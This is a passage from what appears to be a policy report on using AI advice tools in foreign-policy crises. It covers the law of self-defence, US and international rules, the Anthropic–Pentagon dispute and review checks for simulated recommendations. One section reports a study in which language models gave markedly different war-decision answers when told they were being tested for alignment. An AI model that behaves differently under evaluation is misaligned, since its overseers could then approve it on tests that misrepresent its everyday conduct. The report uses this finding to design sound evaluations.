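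Suppose officials alone would choose correctly in 60 of 100 cases, the tool would in 70, and their errors are independent. Only the tool is right in 28 cases, and only the official in 18. If officials switch to the tool's answer half the time in both kinds of case, they get 14 − 9 = 5 more decisions right. But if they accept good corrections 30 per cent of the time and bad ones 60 per cent of the time, they get about 2 fewer right (8.4 − 10.8 = −2.4). The tool's accuracy score does not measure how often officials switch in either kind of case.

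A convincing experiment would therefore measure both. It would randomly assign serving officials to work with the tool, without it, or with a human analyst who had the same information. Each official would record a choice and a level of confidence before receiving any advice. The cases would need known answers, so they could come from a replayable strategy game like the one Lee and colleagues used, but not from real crises. Good results in the game would show that officials use advice sensibly, but not that the tool's advice about a real neighbouring country would be sound.

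Some of the advice should contain a deliberate error that a careful reader could find. If 50 per cent of officials caught it without the tool and 30 per cent with it, about 93 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. The researchers could also test whether officials use the tool to justify decisions they have already made, by checking whether they cite it mainly when it agrees with the choice they recorded beforehand.

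Kahn and colleagues call for experiments with non-commissioned officers and with mid- and late-career officers. SAGE, the Johns Hopkins system in which officials practise a crisis meeting with chatbots, might be a convenient place to start, since its users already make the relevant kind of decision and the chatbots' advice is easy to vary.

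## Which rules cover machine advice, and what they leave out

No single rule governs the advice a machine may give a minister about a foreign crisis. The UN Charter limits what the minister can lawfully order. American directives cover weapons, simulations and intelligence reports, and suppliers' terms forbid a few uses. A recommendation to send escorts could comply with all of these even if nobody had tested whether escorts would calm the dispute.

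### When a state may use force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sets out the two exceptions: the Security Council can authorise force under Article 42, and a state can use necessary and proportionate force under Article 51 to defend itself or an ally against an armed attack. A state that relies on Article 51 must justify its use of force to the Council.

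Many interventions fall outside this ban, including mediation and most sanctions. Warships that only escort tankers through an international strait probably don't breach it either, unless the deployment amounts to a threat. The Charter would matter a great deal if the tool recommended that the escorts fire first, or that aircraft destroy the neighbour's patrol boats in port.

Whether a first strike is lawful depends mainly on timing. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, distinguishes these cases:

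| State of the attack | Is force in self-defence lawful? |
|---|---|
| Under way | Yes |
| Over, but part of a continuing campaign | Generally yes, to prevent the next attack |
| Over, with no further attack in sight | Only within a reasonable time, since a later response is a reprisal |
| Imminent | Lawyers disagree (anticipatory force) |
| Merely possible | No (preventive force) |

In every case, the force must also be proportionate to the aim of defence and necessary, meaning that no peaceful alternative is reasonably available.

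Supporters of anticipatory force usually cite US Secretary of State Daniel Webster, who wrote in 1842 that the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The Pentagon's Law of War Manual also accepts a right to respond to imminent attacks, according to Duke University's *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026). A looser view would let a state act in the "last feasible window of opportunity" before an attack. Lawyers raise this view particularly for cyber operations and weapons of mass destruction, according to *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018). It is attractive when waiting could mean suffering a nuclear strike, but a government can nearly always argue that its best chance to act is about to pass.

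The American attack on Iran in February 2026 revived this argument. In a letter to the Security Council dated 10 March, the United States described the strikes as self-defence and the collective defence of Israel (McBrien, 2026, *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on ‘Operation Epic Fury’ to UNSC*). Waltz (2026), the American ambassador who signed the letter, wrote that Washington had sought a deal to end Iran's nuclear programme and stop it from developing missiles that threatened American forces, but that Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith. Many legal experts consider the attacks unjustified under the Charter, according to The Jerusalem Post. A forecast that Iran would probably attack within a year might not have changed many minds, because much of the dispute is about how imminent an attack must be to justify self-defence, not how likely it is.

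The Charter also does not expressly require good evidence that force will work, so a government can have a sound legal case for a strike that makes its position worse. The just-war tradition in ethics does require such evidence, through the principle of "reasonable prospect of success", which Renic (2026) examines in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*.

### Whether a high probability can establish imminence

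Suppose the tool gives a 90 per cent chance that the neighbour will attack within six months. The best argument for relying on it is that every judgement about a coming attack is a prediction, and governments have always made such predictions from incomplete intelligence. Deeks and colleagues expect machine learning to help states estimate how likely an adversary's preparations are to turn into an attack. If a government may act on an experienced analyst's judgement that missiles will launch tonight, it is hard to see why it should give less weight to a machine with a better record. Article 51 makes self-defence depend on the attack itself, regardless of who or what predicted it.

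In *Influence and Imminence in the Digital Age*, Grimal and Pollard (2022) imagine a future AI system that has calculated every move and countermove in a crisis. The system would first check whether the adversary's threat is credible and breaches Article 2(4), then whether force would be the last resort at the moment of the predicted attack and whether the target is lawful. If all these conditions were met, they argue, the law should allow the state to use force now, even if the predicted attack were three months or three years away. They accept that no present system can predict every outcome with complete accuracy.

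Roscini objects that this mistakes a probability for a certainty. A chess program deals with a fixed board and known moves, while a real crisis has an unlimited number of variables. Even if the attack were certain, the state would still have to show that nothing short of force could avert it. A longer warning weakens the case for immediate force because it leaves more time for mediation. Grimal and Pollard could reply that their system has already ruled out the alternatives, but that would require reliable predictions about interventions that nobody has tried.

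A high probability over a long period also says little about the next few days. If the 90 per cent risk is spread evenly over six months, the chance of an attack within the next week is

1 − 0.1^(7/182) ≈ 8 per cent.

Some of the confusion comes from treating imminence as a question of costs. Deeks and colleagues suggest that a state might estimate the damage from waiting, from striking first, and from striking an adversary that was never going to attack. Suppose these losses are 100, 60 and 50, and p is the probability of an attack. Striking first has the lower expected loss if

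60p + 50(1 − p) < 100p,

or whenever p is above about 56 per cent. That may be a useful calculation for a minister, but Article 51 contains no such threshold. The government could find a strike worthwhile at 56 per cent and still have no legal case at 90 per cent, because the attack was months away and talks were still possible.

The 90 per cent figure is also very difficult to check. States have launched relatively few armed attacks since 1945, and Roscini points out that their circumstances differ so much that one may be a poor guide to another. Over ten such warnings, a system that is right only 70 per cent of the time has a 15 per cent chance of being right at least nine times.

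Roscini concludes that a bare figure of 90 per cent would arguably not be enough, and that the system's output would at least have to include the grounds for it. This seems right. The International Court of Justice has described the requirement of necessity as "strict and objective", with no room for discretion. A forecast can lead officials to evidence, such as fuelled missiles or intercepted orders, that may establish that an attack is imminent, but the number alone adds little to a legal case.

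The state would also have to explain its decision to the Security Council. Deeks and colleagues warn that a government relying on an opaque model may be unable to do so, though an explainable model might make the task easier than it is now. Machine advice could also make force harder to justify. A state must judge necessity on all the information reasonably available, so Roscini thinks AI could raise the standard of care. A government whose own tool had predicted that sanctions would suffice might struggle to explain why it used force anyway.

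### American rules on weapons, models and intelligence

Directive 3000.09, the best-known rule on military AI, would not apply to the escort tool even if the tool were American, because the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and the tool fires nothing. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still described this requirement as American policy in November. According to Roscini, the directive also calls for technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. A minister would benefit from the same requirement for advice.

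Instruction 5000.61 is more relevant. It requires the Pentagon to validate its models and simulations, verify that they do what their designers intended, and have an official accredit them as acceptable for a given use. Somebody would therefore have to justify using a combat model to predict how the neighbour's captains would behave. But the instruction doesn't cover the White House or the State Department. It is also less clear how it applies to a staff officer who asks a chatbot what the neighbour would do, since the officer may not think of the answer as a simulation.

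The *Analytic Standards*, formally Intelligence Community Directive 203, set the vocabulary for probabilities described at the start. They also require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. These are good rules for a forecast, whether a person or a machine produced it, but they did not stop an analyst from turning a chatbot's answer into the false report about a Chinese ship. They also apply only to intelligence analysis, so a planning staff that produces its own assessment with a language model does not have to follow them.

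Congress has dealt with nuclear weapons separately, in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025. The act states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. That principle applies to the steps after the decision, so a president could follow a language model's advice to launch without violating it, as long as people carried out the order. The act for fiscal 2026 ordered the Pentagon to set up a team to write a common framework for assessing its AI models. The framework is due in 2027 and could cover advisory tools if the team includes them.

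The table shows which of these rules would apply to each output of the escort tool.

| Output | Rule that applies |
|---|---|
| Forecast or conditional forecast | Directive 203, if an intelligence agency produces it |
| Simulated outcome | Instruction 5000.61, if the Pentagon uses the simulation |
| Recommendation | None of them directly |

Recommendations involve the largest claims and are subject to the least specific rules. This is partly an unintended result of how the agencies divide their work. Intelligence analysts must not recommend policies, so their standards contain no test for a good recommendation. The rules on simulation cover the model but not the cabinet paper based on its results. Policy staff have always given advice without an official standard of accuracy, and such a standard may have seemed unnecessary when the adviser was a person whom the minister could question.

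### What the January 2026 strategy changed

The Department of War's January 2026 strategy, which also launched the simulation projects described earlier, makes some of these rules easier to set aside. It created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 and Instruction 5000.61 are departmental policy, so the board could apparently waive either, though the strategy mentions neither. Directive 203 comes from the director of national intelligence, so the board presumably cannot waive it.

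The strategy calls for removing "blockers" in a sentence that also mentions testing and certification. The sentence seems to treat testing as one of the blockers, because its list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", but it could also mean removing obstacles to testing.

Suppliers must also be able to deliver their latest models to the department within 30 days of public release, which is a primary criterion for buying them. AI contracts were to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, by 8 July 2026. The strategy's general principle is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a model's actions match what people want it to do.

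The department's reasons have some merit. It regards military AI as a race in which the side that learns faster wins, and it argues that troops should not depend on models that are months or years old. Language models' forecasts have improved month by month, so a ministry that spent two years approving one model would have a much worse forecaster than those available to the public. Field testing can also reveal faults that laboratory testing misses.

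But thirty days is a short time to learn how a new model behaves in a crisis. Models from the same company can give quite different advice, so tests of the old version may not apply to the new one. If a thorough evaluation takes 90 days and the command changes models every 60, the command will have replaced each model before its evaluation is finished. The department could keep the older model for advice and use the newer one for office work, but the strategy doesn't distinguish between these uses.

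The principle about speed has the same weakness. A ship's defences may have only seconds to stop a missile, while a government deciding whether to send escorts usually has days. Roscini quotes Renic's argument that speed is only a means to an end, and recommends limits on speed that leave room for human judgement. The strategy instead makes the speed of deployment a measure of success for its main projects and bases future funding largely on usage and "mission impact". A tool that commanders consult every day would score well on usage even if its advice were poor.

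Congress could put a requirement beyond the board's reach by writing it into statute. In early December 2026, Congress had before it three major proposals to regulate the most capable models, according to Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Transformer's summary doesn't mention any standard for the advice that a military staff passes to the president.

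### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier's terms of use might fill some of these gaps. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has been the main test of how far a supplier can limit military use, although the limits at issue did not concern advice. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but neither limit would stop an officer from asking Claude whether to attack Iran.

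In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the following week the Pentagon formally excluded the company from defence contracts.

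The Pentagon's defenders object to a private company having a say in military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for the forces that depend on it. This is a serious concern for a commander whose software might refuse a task during a battle. The argument is less convincing for this contract, because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the terms and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

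Two courts reached opposite results on largely the same facts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the results differed mainly because the statutes did. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an adversary will compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate it.

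The appeals court did not require evidence of bad intent. It cited an agency where Claude had turned down researchers' questions, and a statement by Anthropic that a possible operation would breach its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the statute did require malice. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

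Two days later, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms also ruled out "battlefield management applications". Freedom Bunker's blog post *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the interview. A ban on battle management might well have covered some military advice. Michael may have meant one of the restrictions that Anthropic had offered to drop, since only two were still in dispute by the end of the talks, according to the court's account.

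For now, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier whose terms it considers a risk, even if the supplier means no harm. Other companies will presumably think carefully before adding their own limits, on advice or anything else. Without such limits, the "any lawful use" clause allows whatever the law allows, and no law forbids a government from asking a language model whether to go to war.

### OpenAI's terms

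OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's deadline. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), but the Pentagon may not use the system to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, or to make other high-stakes decisions that the same rules require a person to approve. The model runs only on cloud servers with OpenAI's safety software, which the company says lets it check that the Pentagon respects the limits.

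The clause on high-stakes decisions applies only where another rule already requires human approval. In the escort case, a minister who accepts the tool's recommendation has given that approval and would satisfy the clause even after spending only ten seconds on the decision.

The principles OpenAI announced on 8 July 2026 in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* address this problem more directly. They rule out support for decisions over the use of force "without appropriate human judgment and accountability" and require that judgement to be meaningful in practice. OpenAI acknowledges that reviewers may defer to a system's output, lack time to assess it or fail to understand it. It promises to consider whether a system allows real judgement, not only whether a person is formally involved.

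Of the American texts discussed here, OpenAI's principles come closest to a rule against automation bias, but they state what a company will support, and OpenAI can revise them. They require AI to be "reliable enough for the purpose" without defining what would be enough for advice on a deployment. They also focus on force and on decisions that directly affect an identifiable person's rights or safety, so advice to impose sanctions on a whole country could fall outside both. OpenAI expects individual cases to form something like case law over time, but it plans to share the precedents within the company, where ministers and the public could not easily consult them.

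### International texts

The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed law on AI, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European defence ministry could therefore use an escort tool without meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Council of Europe's convention on AI also excludes national defence, as Roscini notes. Governments wanted to keep control of their own security. As a result, an AI tool that screens job applicants in Europe faces more specific legal requirements than one that advises on war.

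UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, of December 2024, affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. It also stresses the need for safeguards relating to human judgement and control over the use of force. Resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and this one includes no guidance on how a government should use a forecast.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is more practical. It covers military AI in general, not just weapons. It calls for rigorous testing within well-defined uses, and for training that helps people who use or approve such systems avoid automation bias. Those two measures would address several problems with the escort tool, but the declaration is voluntary and has no inspectors.

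According to Roscini, a 2024 report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the Geneva Academy distinguishes between decision-support tools that describe a situation, those that predict events and those that recommend an action. The ICRC wants such tools to assist human decisions in war, not replace them. It focuses on how the parties fight and stays neutral on whether a government was right to start fighting, so it is not a natural source of rules on advice to intervene.

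The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced further voluntary texts. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. The 2024 summit in Seoul produced the most relevant wording, which calls for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers advice, which the American statute on nuclear decisions leaves out. But the Seoul standard covers only nuclear weapons, and a minister is far more likely to ask a machine about a naval deployment that comes before a nuclear crisis.

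## Checks before a simulated result reaches a decision-maker

A government can set stricter requirements for machine advice than the law does, and Britain already has general rules for this. *The AQuA Book* (2025), the Government Analysis Function's guide for civil service analysts, requires someone independent of the analyst to check every piece of analysis. They check whether a model works as its designers specified and whether it suits the decision. The guidance covers AI, but it applies to all government analysis and is not specific to military or foreign policy advice.

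Public research on foreign policy adds little so far. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 papers and found only 12 that evaluated AI for foreign policy work, seven of which used games such as Diplomacy. Governments may run better tests in secret. A review procedure for the escort tool therefore has to combine checks already tried with a few new ones. Each check catches only some errors, so a recommendation can pass several and still be wrong.

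### Testing the forecasts and the advice

Scoring dated forecasts reveals poor calibration only if there are enough of them. If a well-calibrated tool gives each of 40 events a 30 per cent chance, anywhere from 7 to 18 of them could happen by chance alone. If such events actually happen 45 per cent of the time, the count will still fall within that range more than half the time, and the error will be missed. With 100 forecasts, the same test would detect the error about 87 per cent of the time.

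Wars are too rare to supply those numbers. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, the forecaster Chris Adams warns that questions about very unlikely events often have little practical value, and Joseph Matveyenko recommends forecasting three to twelve months ahead for defence and intelligence. Officials could also score the escort tool on more common events, such as how many tankers the neighbour stops each month. Poor scores on tankers would be a warning about its forecasts of war, although good scores would not validate them.

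Researchers can also test a simulation's assumptions against real wars. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers who had worked on such games over the previous eight years reviewed them in mid-2022. Researchers can use a review like this to correct a model before the next crisis, though it comes too late for the one that prompted it.

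Reviewers repeat the question, reword it, translate it and put it to models from other suppliers to see whether the advice changes. They should also check the question for loaded language. For Jensen and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, at least two people who had not written a scenario checked it for words that might push a model towards one answer. A ministry could check its own questions the same way. Reviewers should not reject all forceful advice, because, as Elbaum and Panter point out, some escalation is desirable.

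Reviewers also have to avoid telling the model that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to play a leader deciding whether to start a war. Each scenario forecast the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost as either high or low, which made 32 versions. Every model rated its willingness to start the war ten times for each version. Average willingness was 20.7 out of 100. When Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", it fell to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing.

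The extra sentence also changed which fact influenced the models most. The chance of success ranked first for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence. When it was added, civilian deaths ranked first for 12, mainly because the models gave less weight to success. A ministry that tests a tool under the heading "safety evaluation" might therefore approve one that weighs these facts differently in daily use.

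Reviewers could use Chupilkin's design to find out what affects the escort tool's advice without relying on the model's own explanation. They could vary the neighbour's orders to its captains, the ally's behaviour and the name of each country. They would need to tell the minister if the names changed the recommendation more than the orders did.

### Testing the assumptions

In 1905 the British General Staff played a wargame about sending troops to Belgium after a German invasion. The scenario assumed that Germany would invade Belgium only after some months of war with France, and with only about seven corps. The game never tested these assumptions, but Halstead's *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars* cites the historian John Gooch's view that it left British strategists believing them, and that the beliefs took years to remove. In 1914 Germany invaded Belgium within days of the war starting.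 The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* credits the 1905 game with anticipating the German plan, although the invasion was a premise of the scenario.

An assumptions log would make this mistake harder to make. The Government Analysis Function recommends recording who made each assumption and why, how reliable it is, how much it affects the result and who approved it. Reviewers can then change each assumption until the recommendation reverses. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025) notes that accurate models and direct data are lacking for how people will behave, so reviewers should spend most of their time on those assumptions.

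Reviewers, not the people who wrote the plan, should choose the adversary's replies. In 1905, Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German General Staff, tested an attack on France several times against his best officers. According to Halstead, the historian Gross argues that Schlieffen deliberately left out the French response he considered most dangerous.

### Separating the prediction from the recommendation

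Every recommendation should come with a "do nothing" option, which continues the present policy and is worked out in as much detail as the others, with its own forecast and drawbacks. Without it, a forecast that war is likely can lead to a decision to send ships before anybody has asked whether the ships would help. Pozniak and Sania make a similar proposal, which is to judge a tool's options partly by whether they include non-escalatory alternatives, legal limits and objections from a team told to attack the plan.

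Someone should also estimate the action's effect before reading the tool's answer. The US Naval War College did something similar in Global 21, where Compton and colleagues kept the AI system's findings apart from the analysts' until comparing them. To estimate the effect of escorts, that person would have to explain what would probably happen without them and why the available cases are a fair comparison.

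Officials may accept this check more readily than expected. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) ran an exercise with senior British officials for *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study commissioned by two intelligence bodies. The officials generally trusted AI more to identify events than to determine causes. They used its output as a reason to investigate further and did not think it justified high-stakes action by itself.

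### Reviewers, signatures, dissent and records

Reviewers should not work for the people who built, bought or use the tool. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, already has a small team that reviews analysis from across the department. For AI in intelligence work, Hughes and colleagues recommend a formal accreditation programme, with each organisation testing whether a system suits a particular problem.

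A named official should then sign the recommendation. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told a US congressional commission in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She was talking about targeting, but the same applies to signing a cabinet paper, so the official should also have to write down which assumption matters most, what evidence supports it and how wrong it would have to be to reverse the advice.

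Any reviewer who disagrees should be able to attach a written dissent, and it should appear on the first page. In October 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau used the main American estimate to dispute that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The bureau was right, but few members of Congress are thought to have read the full estimate before voting to authorise war.

The ministry should keep every prompt, setting and run, including the runs it doesn't report. If a tool recommends escorts 20 per cent of the time, a staff officer who asks ten times has an 89 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Without a full record, nobody else could tell that the officer had picked one answer out of ten. Chupilkin's study shows that such records are practical. It stored the time, model, supplier and a fingerprint of the prompt with each of its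 12,800 answers, because companies can change a model without notice.

The record must also keep simulated events labelled as simulated. On 9 November 1979, somebody mistakenly transmitted a recorded missile-attack scenario beyond the headquarters of North American air defence, and American aircraft took off. Existing checks exposed the error in less than six minutes. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* recommends keeping these labels in every summary and running trials with deliberately introduced faults. It describes a hypothetical case in which three AI systems turn one invented missile strike into three consistent reports, which an officer mistakes for independent confirmation.

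Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American departments, and legislators with security clearances should have access to the whole file. Inspectors general can find out whether a check still exists in practice. In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department's programme to reduce civilian harm had lost staff and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting, according to Military Times. Legislators could not realistically review a file before every deployment, but a fixed deadline for reviewing it afterwards, such as 30 days, would give the signatory a reason to take care.

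### Advice to an ally

If the advice is wrong, an ally that follows it may suffer most of the losses. Before Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, American officers held eight wargames with senior Ukrainian officers to develop the plan. It called for an advance to the Sea of Azov, but after 100 days Ukraine had retaken about 20 kilometres, according to Euromaidan Press' *Why Ukraine's counteroffensive failed* (2023). According to the Washington Post's account, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, American officials blamed poor Ukrainian tactics, including too little ground reconnaissance of minefields. Ukrainian officials said the Americans did not seem to understand how drones had changed the battlefield.

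The result does not show that the games were wrong. Halstead notes that wargamers defended them by arguing that Ukraine did not in the end adopt the plan they produced. But the argument about drones concerns an assumption, and it should take place before an attack. A written list of assumptions would let the ally's officers object to any they know are out of date.

The adviser should also disclose which model it used because, as Pozniak and Sania warn, shared suppliers can cause the same failure in several allied ministries at once. It should disclose what it stands to gain, too. A government that advises its ally to accept escorts may mainly want cheaper oil, or may hope to sell the ally ships. Some evidence will be too secret to share, but the adviser can still say that its plan fails if the neighbour's captains open fire more than a certain share of the time, without revealing how it estimated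 that share.

### Matching the checks to the decision

The full procedure would be excessive for an offer of mediation. The Government Analysis Function scales checks to the likelihood and effect of an error. In foreign policy, it also makes sense to consider whether the government could undo the action. Each row below adds to the checks in the rows above it.

| Action | What the government can undo | Checks to add |
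|---|---|---|
| Offer mediation | Nearly everything, by withdrawing the offer | Scored forecasts, a "do nothing" option and full records |
| Impose sanctions | The sanctions, but not the economic damage | Tests of wording, models and assumptions; an independent reviewer and a named signatory |
| Send escorts | The deployment, but not a clash at sea | A separate estimate of the effect, written dissent and a later report to legislators |
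| Use force | Very little | A second review team, legal review and a briefing from technical experts just before the decision |

Doing nothing can also have irreversible consequences. If an offer of mediation is useful only this week, a month of checks could do more harm than a mistaken offer. The table therefore allows a government to act quickly on low-stakes, reversible options while it examines the others.

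### The escort case

Suppose that the escort tool goes through the checks for a naval deployment, with these invented results.

| Check | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scored forecasts | Of 100 events given a 30 per cent chance, 33 happened | Passes |
| Wording, language and model | Two models usually favour escorts and a third usually opposes them, in every wording and language | Passes with a warning |
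| Assumptions | The advice reverses if captains fire slightly more often than assumed | Fails |
| Other options | Mediation does better than escorts | Fails |
| Separate estimate of the effect | Between 15 points less risk of war and 10 points more | Fails |

The forecast of a 30 per cent risk still holds, so the minister has good reason to take the dispute seriously. The paper should report that the models disagree, but the disagreement is inconclusive because the third model may be the wrong one.

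The recommendation first fails when the reviewers test the assumption about the captains. The simulation put the risk of war at 34 per cent without escorts. If a war costs 100 and the escorts cost 10, they have to bring the risk below 24 per cent. In the toy model of the strait, with 50 meetings at sea, this requires

1 − (1 − 0.25 × q)⁵⁰ < 0.24,

where q is the chance that a captain opens fire at one meeting, and 0.25 is the chance that the shot hits and the hit leads to war. The condition holds only if q is below about 2.2 per cent. The model assumes 2 per cent, while the plausible range runs from 0.5 to 8. Above 3.3 per cent, the escorts make war more likely. Counting the tankers that the warships might protect in a war raises the limit only from 2.2 to about 2.6 per cent.

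Sending escorts may not be the best option even if the model is right about the captains. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 34, and sending escorts has an expected loss of 22 + 10 = 32. If diplomats think mediation would cut the risk by 4 points but add 1 to the loss, its expected loss is 30 + 1 = 31. The diplomats' estimate of a 4-point reduction also needs testing, but mediation is much easier to abandon than escorts if it doesn't work.

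The separate estimate is the most damaging result. The estimator finds no set of similar disputes in which some governments sent escorts, others did not, and the difference was unrelated to the danger. Even at the midpoint of the range, escorts would reduce the risk too little to justify sending them.

The simulation does not support sending escorts, and the official should refuse to sign a paper that claims it does. Sending them could still be the right decision. The minister might do so to keep a promise to the ally, but would have to defend the decision on those grounds.

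With new evidence, the result could still pass the check on assumptions. If the navy had records of about 136 comparable meetings at which the neighbour's captains never fired, it could be 95 per cent confident that q, the chance of a captain firing at any one meeting, was below 2.2 per cent. That limit would apply to future meetings only if the captains' orders stayed the same once the escorts arrived.

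### Time, secrecy, rivals and signatures

Crises often leave little time for checks, but many can be done beforehand. A ministry can score forecasts, compare models and languages, and clear its reviewers months ahead. It can also collect records of past encounters in a strait where it expects trouble. The checks that exposed the false attack warning in 1979 took under six minutes because they were already in place.

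Some work has to wait for the crisis, including the test of the captains' current orders, the comparison of options and any dissent. The reviewers need only minutes to find the value of q that reverses the advice, but gathering evidence about q may take weeks. If there isn't time for enough checks, the Government Analysis Function wants the paper to state this and list the known limitations. A minister who reads that the assumption about the captains is untested may prefer the option that is easiest to undo. Hughes and colleagues also suggest short, optional briefings from technical experts just before a high-stakes meeting.

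Secrecy is a more serious obstacle to outside review, though it doesn't prevent independent review inside the government. Before a crisis, outsiders can test a tool on invented scenarios, and Pozniak and Sania propose secure facilities where auditors could examine sensitive systems. A model may treat real countries differently from invented ones, so reviewers with clearances would have to repeat the tests with real names. During a crisis, only those reviewers can see the evidence, and inspectors general and legislators will usually have to wait until it is over.

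A rival may also act while the reviewers are still working. Checks done in peacetime don't delay decisions in a crisis, and armed forces are already doing some. For example, *From Strategy to Code* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2025) reports that NATO's training centre in Stavanger tested language models on a range of wargaming tasks in November 2025, in its first AI-enabled experiment. For the remaining checks, the government has to compare the harm from delay with the harm from the mistakes a check would prevent. If a day's review has a 20 per cent chance of stopping a deployment that would leave the government 10 units worse off, it prevents an expected loss of 2 units. The review should go ahead if a day's delay would do less harm than that, which is likely when the decision is about sending escorts but not when a ship is under missile attack.

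A signature can easily become a formality, especially if the official signs dozens of papers a week. The ministry can test whether officials read papers carefully by planting errors in practice ones. Britain's energy department already trains staff on a deliberately sabotaged model. An official who normally catches half of such errors would have about a 3 per cent chance of missing five in a row, so five straight misses would be good evidence that the official isn't reading carefully. This test has to take place before a crisis, because nobody should plant an error in a paper about a real one. During the crisis, the minister can ask the official to explain, without notes, what would reverse the recommendation.
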